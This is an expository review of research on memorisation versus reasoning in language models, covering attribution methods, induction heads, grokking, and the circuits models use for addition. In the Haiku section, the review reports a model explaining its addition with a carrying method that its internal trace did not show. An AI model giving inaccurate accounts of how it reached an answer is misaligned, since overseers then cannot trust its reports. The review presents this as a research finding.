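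Razeghi and colleagues also counted how often the first number occurred within five words of the correct answer. When they sorted problems by this count, the gap in multiplication grew to 89.9 points. This is closer to what we would expect if the model were recalling answers, since such passages might contain the multiplication itself. But the researchers say they are not making a causal claim, and frequency is hard to separate from difficulty. Round numbers such as 20 and 50 are common and also easy to multiply.

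GPT-J is also an old and weak model, and it answered without writing any steps. Familiarity still affected later models in the cipher tests, GPT-4 more than o1.

Later work extended the comparison from numbers to phrases. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) counted how often pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, appeared in the training data of the Pythia models. In models with more than 410 million parameters, accuracy on tests that included trivia and school mathematics generally rose with the number of pairs. The paper points out that recall would explain this, but so would better generalisation from more relevant training text.

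A related measure compares the model's predictions with those of a program that only looks up text in the training data. The program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs there and predicts the next word from what followed that run. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines "distributional memorization" as the rank correlation between the program's probabilities and the model's. A high value means the model's predictions follow the phrase statistics of its training data. However, a model that had learned a procedure would also match the program's predictions wherever the training text was correct.

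### How a general procedure can depend on frequency

A model may apply a procedure more reliably to common inputs than to rare ones. To multiply 23 by 18, it has to represent both numbers, find the partial products and add them. Training adjusts the vector for "23" whenever that token appears in the text, and strengthens a stored product such as 3 × 8 = 24 whenever that product appears. Rare numbers get fewer of these updates, even if the procedure is the same for all numbers.

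Errors compound over several steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If each of four steps succeeds 99% of the time for common numbers but 85% for rare ones, overall accuracy is 96% for common numbers and 52% for rare ones, even though the model uses the same procedure for both. So a frequency effect is evidence that a model depends on what it has stored, but it doesn't show that the model stored the answer.

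In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) deleted different kinds of training text to test how a procedure depends on each. They trained small models from scratch on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. In the two-step training problems, multiplication always came before addition. The test problems reversed the order, as in (7 + 45) × 3 = 156. A model with 152 million parameters eventually solved all 200 test problems, so it had learned more than the sequences in its training data.

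The researchers then went back to a point where this model solved only 17 problems, and continued its training without one kind of text. The table gives the average number of problems solved over three runs.

| Text removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 143.7 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

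The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have scored zero partly because it never learned how to set out its answers. The result for single facts is easier to interpret. These facts never showed two operations in sequence, yet the model solved fewer two-step problems without them, as one would expect if the procedure drew on stored results.

### Do attribution methods agree?

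The rankings of individual documents are less stable than the slope example suggests. Ruis and colleagues compared their two models on the same 36 questions and found an average correlation of 0.02 between the models' influence scores. They suggest that the larger model relies on very different data than the smaller one does.

Lee and colleagues found similarly little agreement even between training runs on identical text. When they changed the random starting point or a training setting, correlations between the runs' rankings of individual blocks of text ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. But the same kinds of text stood out each time. The conclusion that reasoning answers depend on documents with procedures may therefore be more reliable than any list of those documents.

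Lee and colleagues' scores also failed to predict the results of retraining when the scores covered a whole training run, although they worked well over stretches of 100 steps. This shows that a mathematically careful estimate can fail over a long run. It doesn't refute the slope results, because Lee and colleagues used a different method, MAGIC, and didn't test EK-FAC.

EK-FAC has also had problems. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used it to find the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Training without the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Some documents had scored higher partly because of common function words and isolated tokens. Shared phrases such as "Substituting the values into the formula" could raise the scores of slope solutions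 in the same way.

Matlin and colleagues also cite evidence that the most influential documents for a fact may not state it, and may instead support the answer through general associations with the people or relations involved. If these documents lack the answer, that does not by itself show that the model reasoned. In the Cohere study, the 500 most influential documents lacked the answer to 45% of the smaller model's factual questions and 70% of the larger model's, although the models also got half of these questions wrong.

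Which documents appear influential also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used gradients, while others measured similarity in internal activity, meaning or wording. Agreement between these groups was low. Even among gradient methods, full rankings with and without the Hessian were almost uncorrelated.

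However, the scores from one gradient method could often predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as agreement about the documents' relative importance. But they fitted a separate equation for each question, and the equation could reverse the order of the scores, so the predictions could be good even if the two methods ranked the documents in opposite orders. Schoenegger and Roth studied only fine-tuning data and did not try to establish which method is right.

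Retraining can settle such disagreements in small models, where it is practical. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to trace a model's circuits, rather than its answers, back to training texts. It then tests the results by changing the training data.

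## How does training produce a general mechanism rather than a stored table?

Many parts of a model contribute to each answer, so tracing answers to training texts reveals little about how any one rule formed. Researchers can learn more by choosing a mechanism they already understand and tracking how it develops during training. They have done this for attention heads that continue repeated text and for a small network's method of adding numbers.

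### Continuing a nonsense string

Suppose a language model receives the string "mip dax vok lun mip", in which each made-up word is one token. It will probably predict "dax", because "dax" followed "mip" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction:

1. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at "dax" then records both that the token is "dax" and that "mip" came before it.
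2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "mip" forms a query that matches any position marked as coming after "mip". Only "dax" has that mark. The head copies "dax" to the final position, which raises its probability as the next token.

If the matching position has a scaled score of 6 and the other four have 0, the softmax gives "dax" a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4) ≈ 0.99. The induction head has to be in a later layer than the head that writes the mark, because it can only match a mark that is already there.

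Neither step depends on which tokens are in the string, so "mip" and "dax" need not have appeared together in the training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer model to predict the repeated parts of random token strings. Every string was new, so storing old ones did not help. The model's errors fell sharply when induction heads formed, and it predicted strings outside the training data as well as those in it.

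This is still pattern completion. The heads predict that whatever followed a token earlier in the text will follow it again. Given "On Monday the baker sold 15 rolls. On Tuesday the baker sold", they raise the probability of "15", although Monday's sales don't determine Tuesday's. When copying is wrong, other parts of the model have to outweigh the heads.

The heads meet the definition of reasoning because the mark on "dax" is an intermediate result and the procedure works on strings the model has not stored. But they meet it in a very weak sense, since the answer was already in the prompt and the model only had to find it.

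### Tracing the heads to their training texts

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traced both kinds of head to their training texts in four Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters and public training data. Influence scores estimated how each text affected a head's performance. The researchers scored every text from the stretch of training in which the heads appeared, so they could not miss rare documents from that stretch, whereas the Cohere study could.

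They then retrained the models on altered data. The heads formed later when they removed the most influential texts, up to 10% of the total, and sooner when they repeated those texts. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts made almost no difference. In all cases, the heads eventually reached similar strength.

Recall would not recover in this way, because a model that never trains on someone's phone number can't recite it, however much other text it sees. Induction heads formed anyway, presumably because copying helps to predict many different texts. They kept strengthening even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts in part of this period.

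The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included XML, a data format in which labels come in matching pairs, and LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. One was the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. In such texts, a model can often predict what comes next by copying what followed the same characters earlier.

To test whether the repetition itself mattered, the researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the influential texts and write programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding these texts raised the induction heads' scores by about 10% to 16% in the four models, which suggests that the heads developed more from the structure of the texts than from their subject matter. When the researchers added 100,000 texts, natural ones worked better than generated ones, so variety seems to have helped too.

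The texts also affected in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The researchers measured this ability by comparing a model's errors at the 500th token with its errors over the first 50. In-context learning improved when the induction heads got stronger and worsened when they got weaker. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but accept that something else could explain both changes. For example, repetitive text might have trained other parts of the model that use context.

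They also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but only to inspect the most influential texts. The retraining results therefore come from small models.

### Memorising first, then finding the rule

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to work out a network's entire method. Addition modulo 7 is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 6. The clock returns to 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 is 2.

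Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all of these training sums correctly but did badly on the rest, as one would expect from a stored table. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

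The network had learned to add by rotation. Its method is easier to follow modulo 7. Imagine the numbers 0 to 6 evenly spaced around a circle, so that each step is 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4°. The network finds 5 + 4 as follows:

1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The number 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43.
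2. The attention and feedforward layers combine these values using two standard identities:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle. The output layer then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 2 is exactly at this point, so it scores 1.

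On this circle, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 also score fairly high, at 0.62. With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, and the network could easily output one of them instead of the right answer. It therefore uses several circles with steps of different sizes and adds up the scores. The table shows how this works for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
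| Steps of 51.4° | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Steps of 102.9° | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Steps of 154.3° | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network for 113 used five circles. To check that it depended on them, the researchers removed the circles' contributions from the output, and performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else instead, the network's loss, which measures its error, fell by 70%. This suggests that the network computed its answers with the five circles and that the rest of the output was mostly noise. The researchers' other networks used different numbers of circles, but every one that learned to generalise with weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small, used some version of this method.

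Later research found related methods in another kind of network and for another operation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on modular addition also grokked and used the same identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer learned modular multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, which is 6 modulo 7. Multiplying 5 by 4 directly gives 20, which also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

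Earlier studies concluded that networks multiplied by a less orderly method that used many frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that those studies had used a mathematical tool suited to addition, and that the pattern became simple with the equivalent tool for multiplication. Failure to find a rule in a network's weights is therefore weak evidence that the network stored a table.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

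Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, by 0.1% with Nanda and colleagues' settings. A weight changed only by this decay would fall to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. Weights stay large only if they reduce the network's errors enough to offset the shrinkage.

A stored table needs more weight with each added sum, while the rotation method needs about the same amount for any number of training sums. Suppose that each stored sum needs 1 unit of weight and the method needs 1,000 in total. Storing 500 sums then takes less weight than the method, but storing 3,830 takes more. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats modular addition as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

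Nanda and colleagues could watch the change happen. At different points in training, they removed the contributions of the five circles and tested the network on sums from its training set:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network became better at these sums even without the circles, so it was storing the answers.
- From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, removing the circles did more and more damage. The network was gradually switching to the rotation method, although its results on unseen sums were still poor.
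- From about 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the stored answers, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improved.

A test of the network's outputs alone, halfway through training, would have suggested that it had only memorised answers, even though much of the general method was already in place. Such a test can miss a general rule when the network also has stored answers.

Further experiments mostly support this explanation. Without weight decay or a similar technique, the networks never learned the rule. Networks trained on only 10% or 20% of the possible sums did not learn it within 40,000 passes. Those trained on 60% or more learned it without a delay. For addition modulo 53, where a table would be much smaller, networks generalised only after the researchers made weight decay five times stronger.

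But the penalty for storing examples can't be the only factor. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on 10% of the sums, about 16,000, memorised them and never generalised. That is four times as many sums as were enough for networks to generalise modulo 113, so the share of the table in the training set seems to matter as well as the number of examples. The kind of penalty matters too. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, sometimes led to grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

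Developers might also discourage memorisation through a network's design. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes restricting the network so that it has less freedom to store answers, and predicts that the network will then skip the memorisation stage.

Grokking also depends on a limited set of training examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new five-digit additions at every step, it learned without first memorising, since there are about 10 billion possible pairs. When they gave it only 700 additions, it memorised them and then grokked. The model that learned to continue random strings also memorised first and then grokked when it had only 512 strings.

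Ordinary web text resembles the unlimited case, while an exam question with thousands of copies online resembles the limited one. A language model might therefore learn a general method from varied text and also store answers to popular questions. Results from a one-layer network trained on a single task can't confirm this. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

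### What the training text has to show

The arrangement of the training text also affects what a model can learn. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* argues that models learn to reason in steps when each next token depends on only a little of the preceding text.

The text "Stock 48. Sell 15, stock 33. Bake 12, stock 45. Sell 20, stock" continues with 25, and a model needs only the last stock figure and the last sale to find that number. If the text left out the running totals, the model would have to use every earlier entry. The paper calls the running total a state, a short summary that makes the earlier steps unnecessary.

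States greatly reduce the number of examples that a model needs. Imagine a task with ten stages, three possible states at each stage, and free movement from any state to any state at the next stage. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes through the task, but only 9 × 9 = 81 different transitions between neighbouring stages. A model that has learned all 81 can follow any route, including one it has never seen. The paper proves a limit for random examples:

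examples needed ≤ number of transitions / share of routes left uncovered

To cover 95% of the routes in this task, a model would need at most 81 / 0.05 = 1,620 examples on average, less than 3% of the total.

The researchers tested this by training transformers on artificial sequences. The number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of transitions. Some models learned more than 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them. Models trained on short routes could also follow longer ones.

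In another experiment, however, the researchers applied a different substitution code to each block of a sequence, which hid the structure without destroying it. The transformers then needed many more examples, roughly as many as if they had to learn the transitions in each block separately. A model that discovered the structure would have needed no more examples than before.

This account explains how a model can combine known steps in a new order, but not how it learns a step it has never seen. Each step could be an entry in a small stored table. The modular addition network, by contrast, correctly answered thousands of sums that were missing from its training data.

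The same paper also tested states in ordinary algebra by training versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve equations while writing out the current equation at different intervals. Models that wrote it more often were more accurate and needed fewer examples. Models that listed only operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", were no more accurate than a model that gave the answer directly.

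Writing the state often also made the models less robust to errors. In one test, the researchers replaced the model's next operation with a random one 30% of the time. A model that wrote the equation after every operation then solved 190 problems, compared with 428 for one that never wrote it. The second model probably relied less on its written steps, so errors in them affected it less.

To see whether real reasoning has this structure, the researchers let two larger Qwen3 models attend only to the question and the most recent part of their own text. With a window less than a tenth as long as the average solution, the models kept at least 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and 65% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions.

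This shows that the models often need only recent text to continue a solution, but not that they reason, because recitation can work the same way. A model reciting a stored solution to a GSM8K problem might need only the last few lines, much as Llama 3.1 70B did when reciting the Harry Potter book.

### Training on meaningless sequences

Web text mixes facts with examples of procedures, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences that contained no facts. Some sequences consisted of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". In others, the model had to repeat a list, remove duplicates from it, or predict rows of 0s and 1s generated by a simple rule. The researchers then trained each model further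 on a practical task, such as sorting, addition or finding an item in a long sequence.

Some kind of early training improved later performance on every task, but the sequences that helped varied by task. Training on nested brackets helped models find an item in a long sequence, while training on brackets that matched but were not properly nested did not. On multiplication, some models first trained on meaningless sequences did better than one first trained on ordinary web text.

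To find out where the benefit was stored, Shinnick and colleagues moved only some of the trained layers into a new model. When the original model had practised repeating lists, a new model that received only its attention layers found the hidden item 99.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for one that received everything. The attention layers seem to have learned something that transferred to the new task, while other parts seem to have become too specialised. This fits the evidence from induction heads, where repetitive text trained attention to find and copy earlier tokens, although Shinnick and colleagues did not identify the circuits involved.

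Feedforward layers were more useful for some other tasks. When the researchers combined attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with feedforward layers from one trained on rows of 0s and 1s, the new model did well on all four tasks in the comparison:

| Starting weights | Finding an item | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates, all layers | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
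| Rows of 0s and 1s, all layers | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention from the first, feedforward from the second | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

In reversed addition, the digits are in reverse order. Some results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

The early training may have helped only by giving the weights a better overall size, which can make later learning easier. The researchers tested this by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Most of the benefit disappeared for finding an item and for addition, so the arrangement of the weights mattered. For sorting and language modelling, part of the benefit remained, which suggests that size helped there.

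Memorizing these sequences can't explain the gains, because the sequences contained no answers to the later tasks. But the models still needed further training on each task, and most had only two layers. Shinnick and colleagues also say they cannot explain why particular sequences help with particular skills.

### When memorisers seem to abstract

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) studies how rules form by comparing when a model learns general patterns about verbs and when it learns how individual verbs behave. In English, "give" and "sell" often come before "to" and a recipient, while "go" and "walk" often come before "to" and a place. At many points during GPT-2 small's training, the researchers compared the words it predicted after each verb followed by "to the".

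GPT-2's predictions for two classes of verb separated about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes, both changes happened at the same time. Jian and Manning also tested a simple program that counted which words occurred near each verb, and it learned differences between individual verbs first. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards learning abstract classes.

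Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a learner can seem to learn classes first without any abstraction. They simulated learners that stored information about each verb separately and shared none of it between verbs. One version started with equal probabilities for all words and moved smoothly towards the correct probabilities for each verb. It seemed to learn classes first in 85% of runs.

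Another version estimated probabilities from counts:

probability of a word after a verb = (times seen + k) / (total words seen after the verb + k × 1,000)

The vocabulary had 1,000 words, and k set how much weight the learner gave to its initial assumption that all words were equally likely. After a single observation, a learner with k = 0.001 gives the observed word a probability of 1.001 / 2 ≈ 50%. With k = 1, the probability is 2 / 1,001 ≈ 0.2%. The first learner immediately treats verbs as very different if they happen to occur with different words, while the second changes its predictions slowly.

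| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie or no clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

The way Jian and Manning measured learning explains this. They counted a class as learned when verbs were reliably closer to others in their class than to verbs outside it, even if the differences were tiny. Houghton and Kapatsinski counted individual verbs as learned only when the average difference within a class passed a fixed size. A slow learner can meet the first condition long before the second.

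The simulations, which used invented verb data, show that the order of learning is poor evidence for abstract classes, but not that GPT-2 lacks them. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether class knowledge and verb knowledge are separate in a neural network, since part of what a model learns about "give" is what it shares with "sell".

Their criticism doesn't affect the main evidence for induction heads or addition by rotation. In both cases, researchers identified the mechanism and tested it on new strings or sums, rather than inferring it from the order in which the model learned things.

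A stricter way to read learning curves is to compare them with what a perfect rule could achieve. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) used strings from an artificial grammar, where knowing the whole grammar would save 14.51 bits compared with knowing none of it. If a model's savings grow towards this limit on both familiar and unseen strings, it is learning the grammar. If its savings on familiar strings exceed the limit, it must also have stored information about which strings it saw. The method requires the exact rules that generated the text, which nobody has for the web pages that language models train on.

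## What happens inside a model when it adds numbers or combines facts?

Researchers can also record what happens inside a trained language model while it answers a question. The record is hard to interpret because a feedforward layer has thousands of neurons (the entries in its longer list of numbers), and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

One way around this problem is an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, make these graphs.

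### From neurons to a graph

1. They build a replacement model. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the original's feedforward layers using features, which are patterns of activity that often stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Training penalises errors and also penalises having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token.
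2. They draw the graph. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature drives later features and the output.
3. They intervene in the original model. They turn a group of features up or down and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of each link in the graph is

link = activity of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second

and a feature's total input is the sum of the links that lead to it. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5. The links are 3 and 2, so "say Austin" receives 5. If the researchers switched off "Texas", it would receive only 2.

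Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the items in the graph and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by a fifth. The researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand.

### How far to trust a graph

Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of their test cases. For each prompt they study, they therefore add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and two models can give the same output by different methods, so the researchers also intervene in the original model.

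In their interventions, the researchers often push features to the opposite of their normal value, or further, which may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. A change in the answer then shows that the features can affect it, but not how much they normally contribute.

The method also does not explain attention. The researchers copy the attention weights from the original model's normal run and hold them fixed, both in the graph and during interventions. A graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular position. For the baker's question, a graph might show how the model gets 33 from 48 and 15, but not how it picked out the relevant numbers, which is a large part of solving a word problem.

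In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a replacement model with 30 million features. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", a crucial step between the "antonym" and "large" features seems to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, so the graph doesn't show it.

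The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The examples are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but they don't show how often the model uses them.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph shows it working out the rough size and the last digit in parallel:

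1. On the size route, features for the approximate values of the two numbers drive a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This drives a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 drive a feature for adding such a pair. This drives a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two routes then combine. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, since 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away.

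Another route has intermediate precision. Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of these routes lookup-table features because they link a particular pair of inputs to a property of the sum, much like a printed addition table.

They also explain why the model needs this middle step. A feature adds up one contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the two totals contain the contributions from 1 and 2 as first numbers and from 3 and 4 as second numbers. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, even though neither pair adds up to 5. A single step therefore can't produce a feature that is active exactly when the sum is 5. The model first needs features for particular pairs, which a later feature can combine to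 detect a sum of 5.

Interventions in Haiku mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But when they reversed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 that the same logic predicts. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. It is clearer that disrupting one route left the other mostly intact.

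Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Their graph for the answer in this conversation had the same features as before and did not show that method, though the graph covers only part of the model and could have missed a carrying step. The researchers suggest the mismatch arose because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it got the answer.

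The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45, which is 6 + 39. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

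The citation result is better evidence against recall than the original sum, which the model could easily have memorized. A citation's year could also be in the training data, but if Haiku had simply recalled 1995, swapping an addition feature should not have changed the year to 1998.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For example, it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9 as an answer, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the next step when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. Lindsey and colleagues say they do not yet know how the model determines that a text requires addition, or which numbers to add.

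### Rotation in open models

Outsiders can't examine Haiku's weights, but they can study models that anyone can download. Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) tested three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vectors representing these numbers lie close to a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. One part of each vector grows steadily with the number, like height on the staircase. The rest goes around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

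They propose that the models add by rotation, as the small network trained on modular addition did. The sum 36 + 59 would work like this:

- On the circle of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The number 36 is in the same place as 6, at 216°, and 59 is in the same place as 9, at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and 180°. That is the position of 5, the last digit.
- On the circle of 100, each unit is 3.6°. The two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

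As in the small network, the extra circles help separate neighbouring answers. The answers 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95 on the circle of 100, but 36° from it on the circle of 10.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with a helix approximation of the right number's vector. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average. The right number's actual vector raised it by 8.34, and a standard statistical summary with as many components as the helix raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore keeps most of the information the model uses for addition. It did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including division, so the vectors must contain information that the helix leaves out.

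In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, a group of feedforward layers produces the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, which is the central step in their account. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

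### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They examined single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models during addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough to produce most correct answers.

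Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. When the model computes 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, and a third raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158 would be the only number whose score all three raised, even though no single neuron identifies it.

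Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and describe it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of pattern, such as a range of results, but the matching was fairly loose because a neuron needed only a little over 60% overlap with a pattern to count.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum is divisible by 5 is a heuristic in one account and part of the circle of 5 in the other. Ameisen and colleagues, who found similar patterns in Haiku, say their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics. The accounts differ on how these neurons are organised. If the neurons follow separate rules, the rules may not cover some sums, whereas a rotation should work the same way for every number in its range.

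### An addition module for months and weekdays

Later work on Llama 3.1 8B supports the more organised view, at least for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though its vectors for the months form a circle of 12, where the obvious method would be to go halfway around.

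Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by the company where much of this research took place, breaks the sum into smaller ones. Each circle needs only the remainder after division by its period:

| Circle | Six | August (8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and larger circles can distinguish between them.

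To test this account, Feucht and colleagues looked for the part of the model's activity that holds the sum and copied it from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across such tests, it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. When they copied it from a month question into an addition prompt, the model never named a month, and it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

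The same test shows that when Llama gives a wrong answer, it has often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. For example, it can't say which month is twenty months after October. October is month 10, so the correct sum is 30. When the researchers copied the model's activity from such questions, that activity still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one feedforward layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle, and the outputs within a group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that circle. Nikankin and colleagues' description of separate rules leaves out this coordination.

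The neurons may also perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Rotation requires products such as cos x cos y, with one factor from each number. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from the first number and another from the second, and multiply them. But on ordinary sums, both signals in all 28 neurons mix the two numbers, and Feucht and colleagues do not show that any neuron calculates the products exactly.

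Some of the evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to change answers by moving the model's activity around them. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. The researchers studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February. Llama was surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 12, so it may have stored a short list that matches 13 with January and 14 with February.

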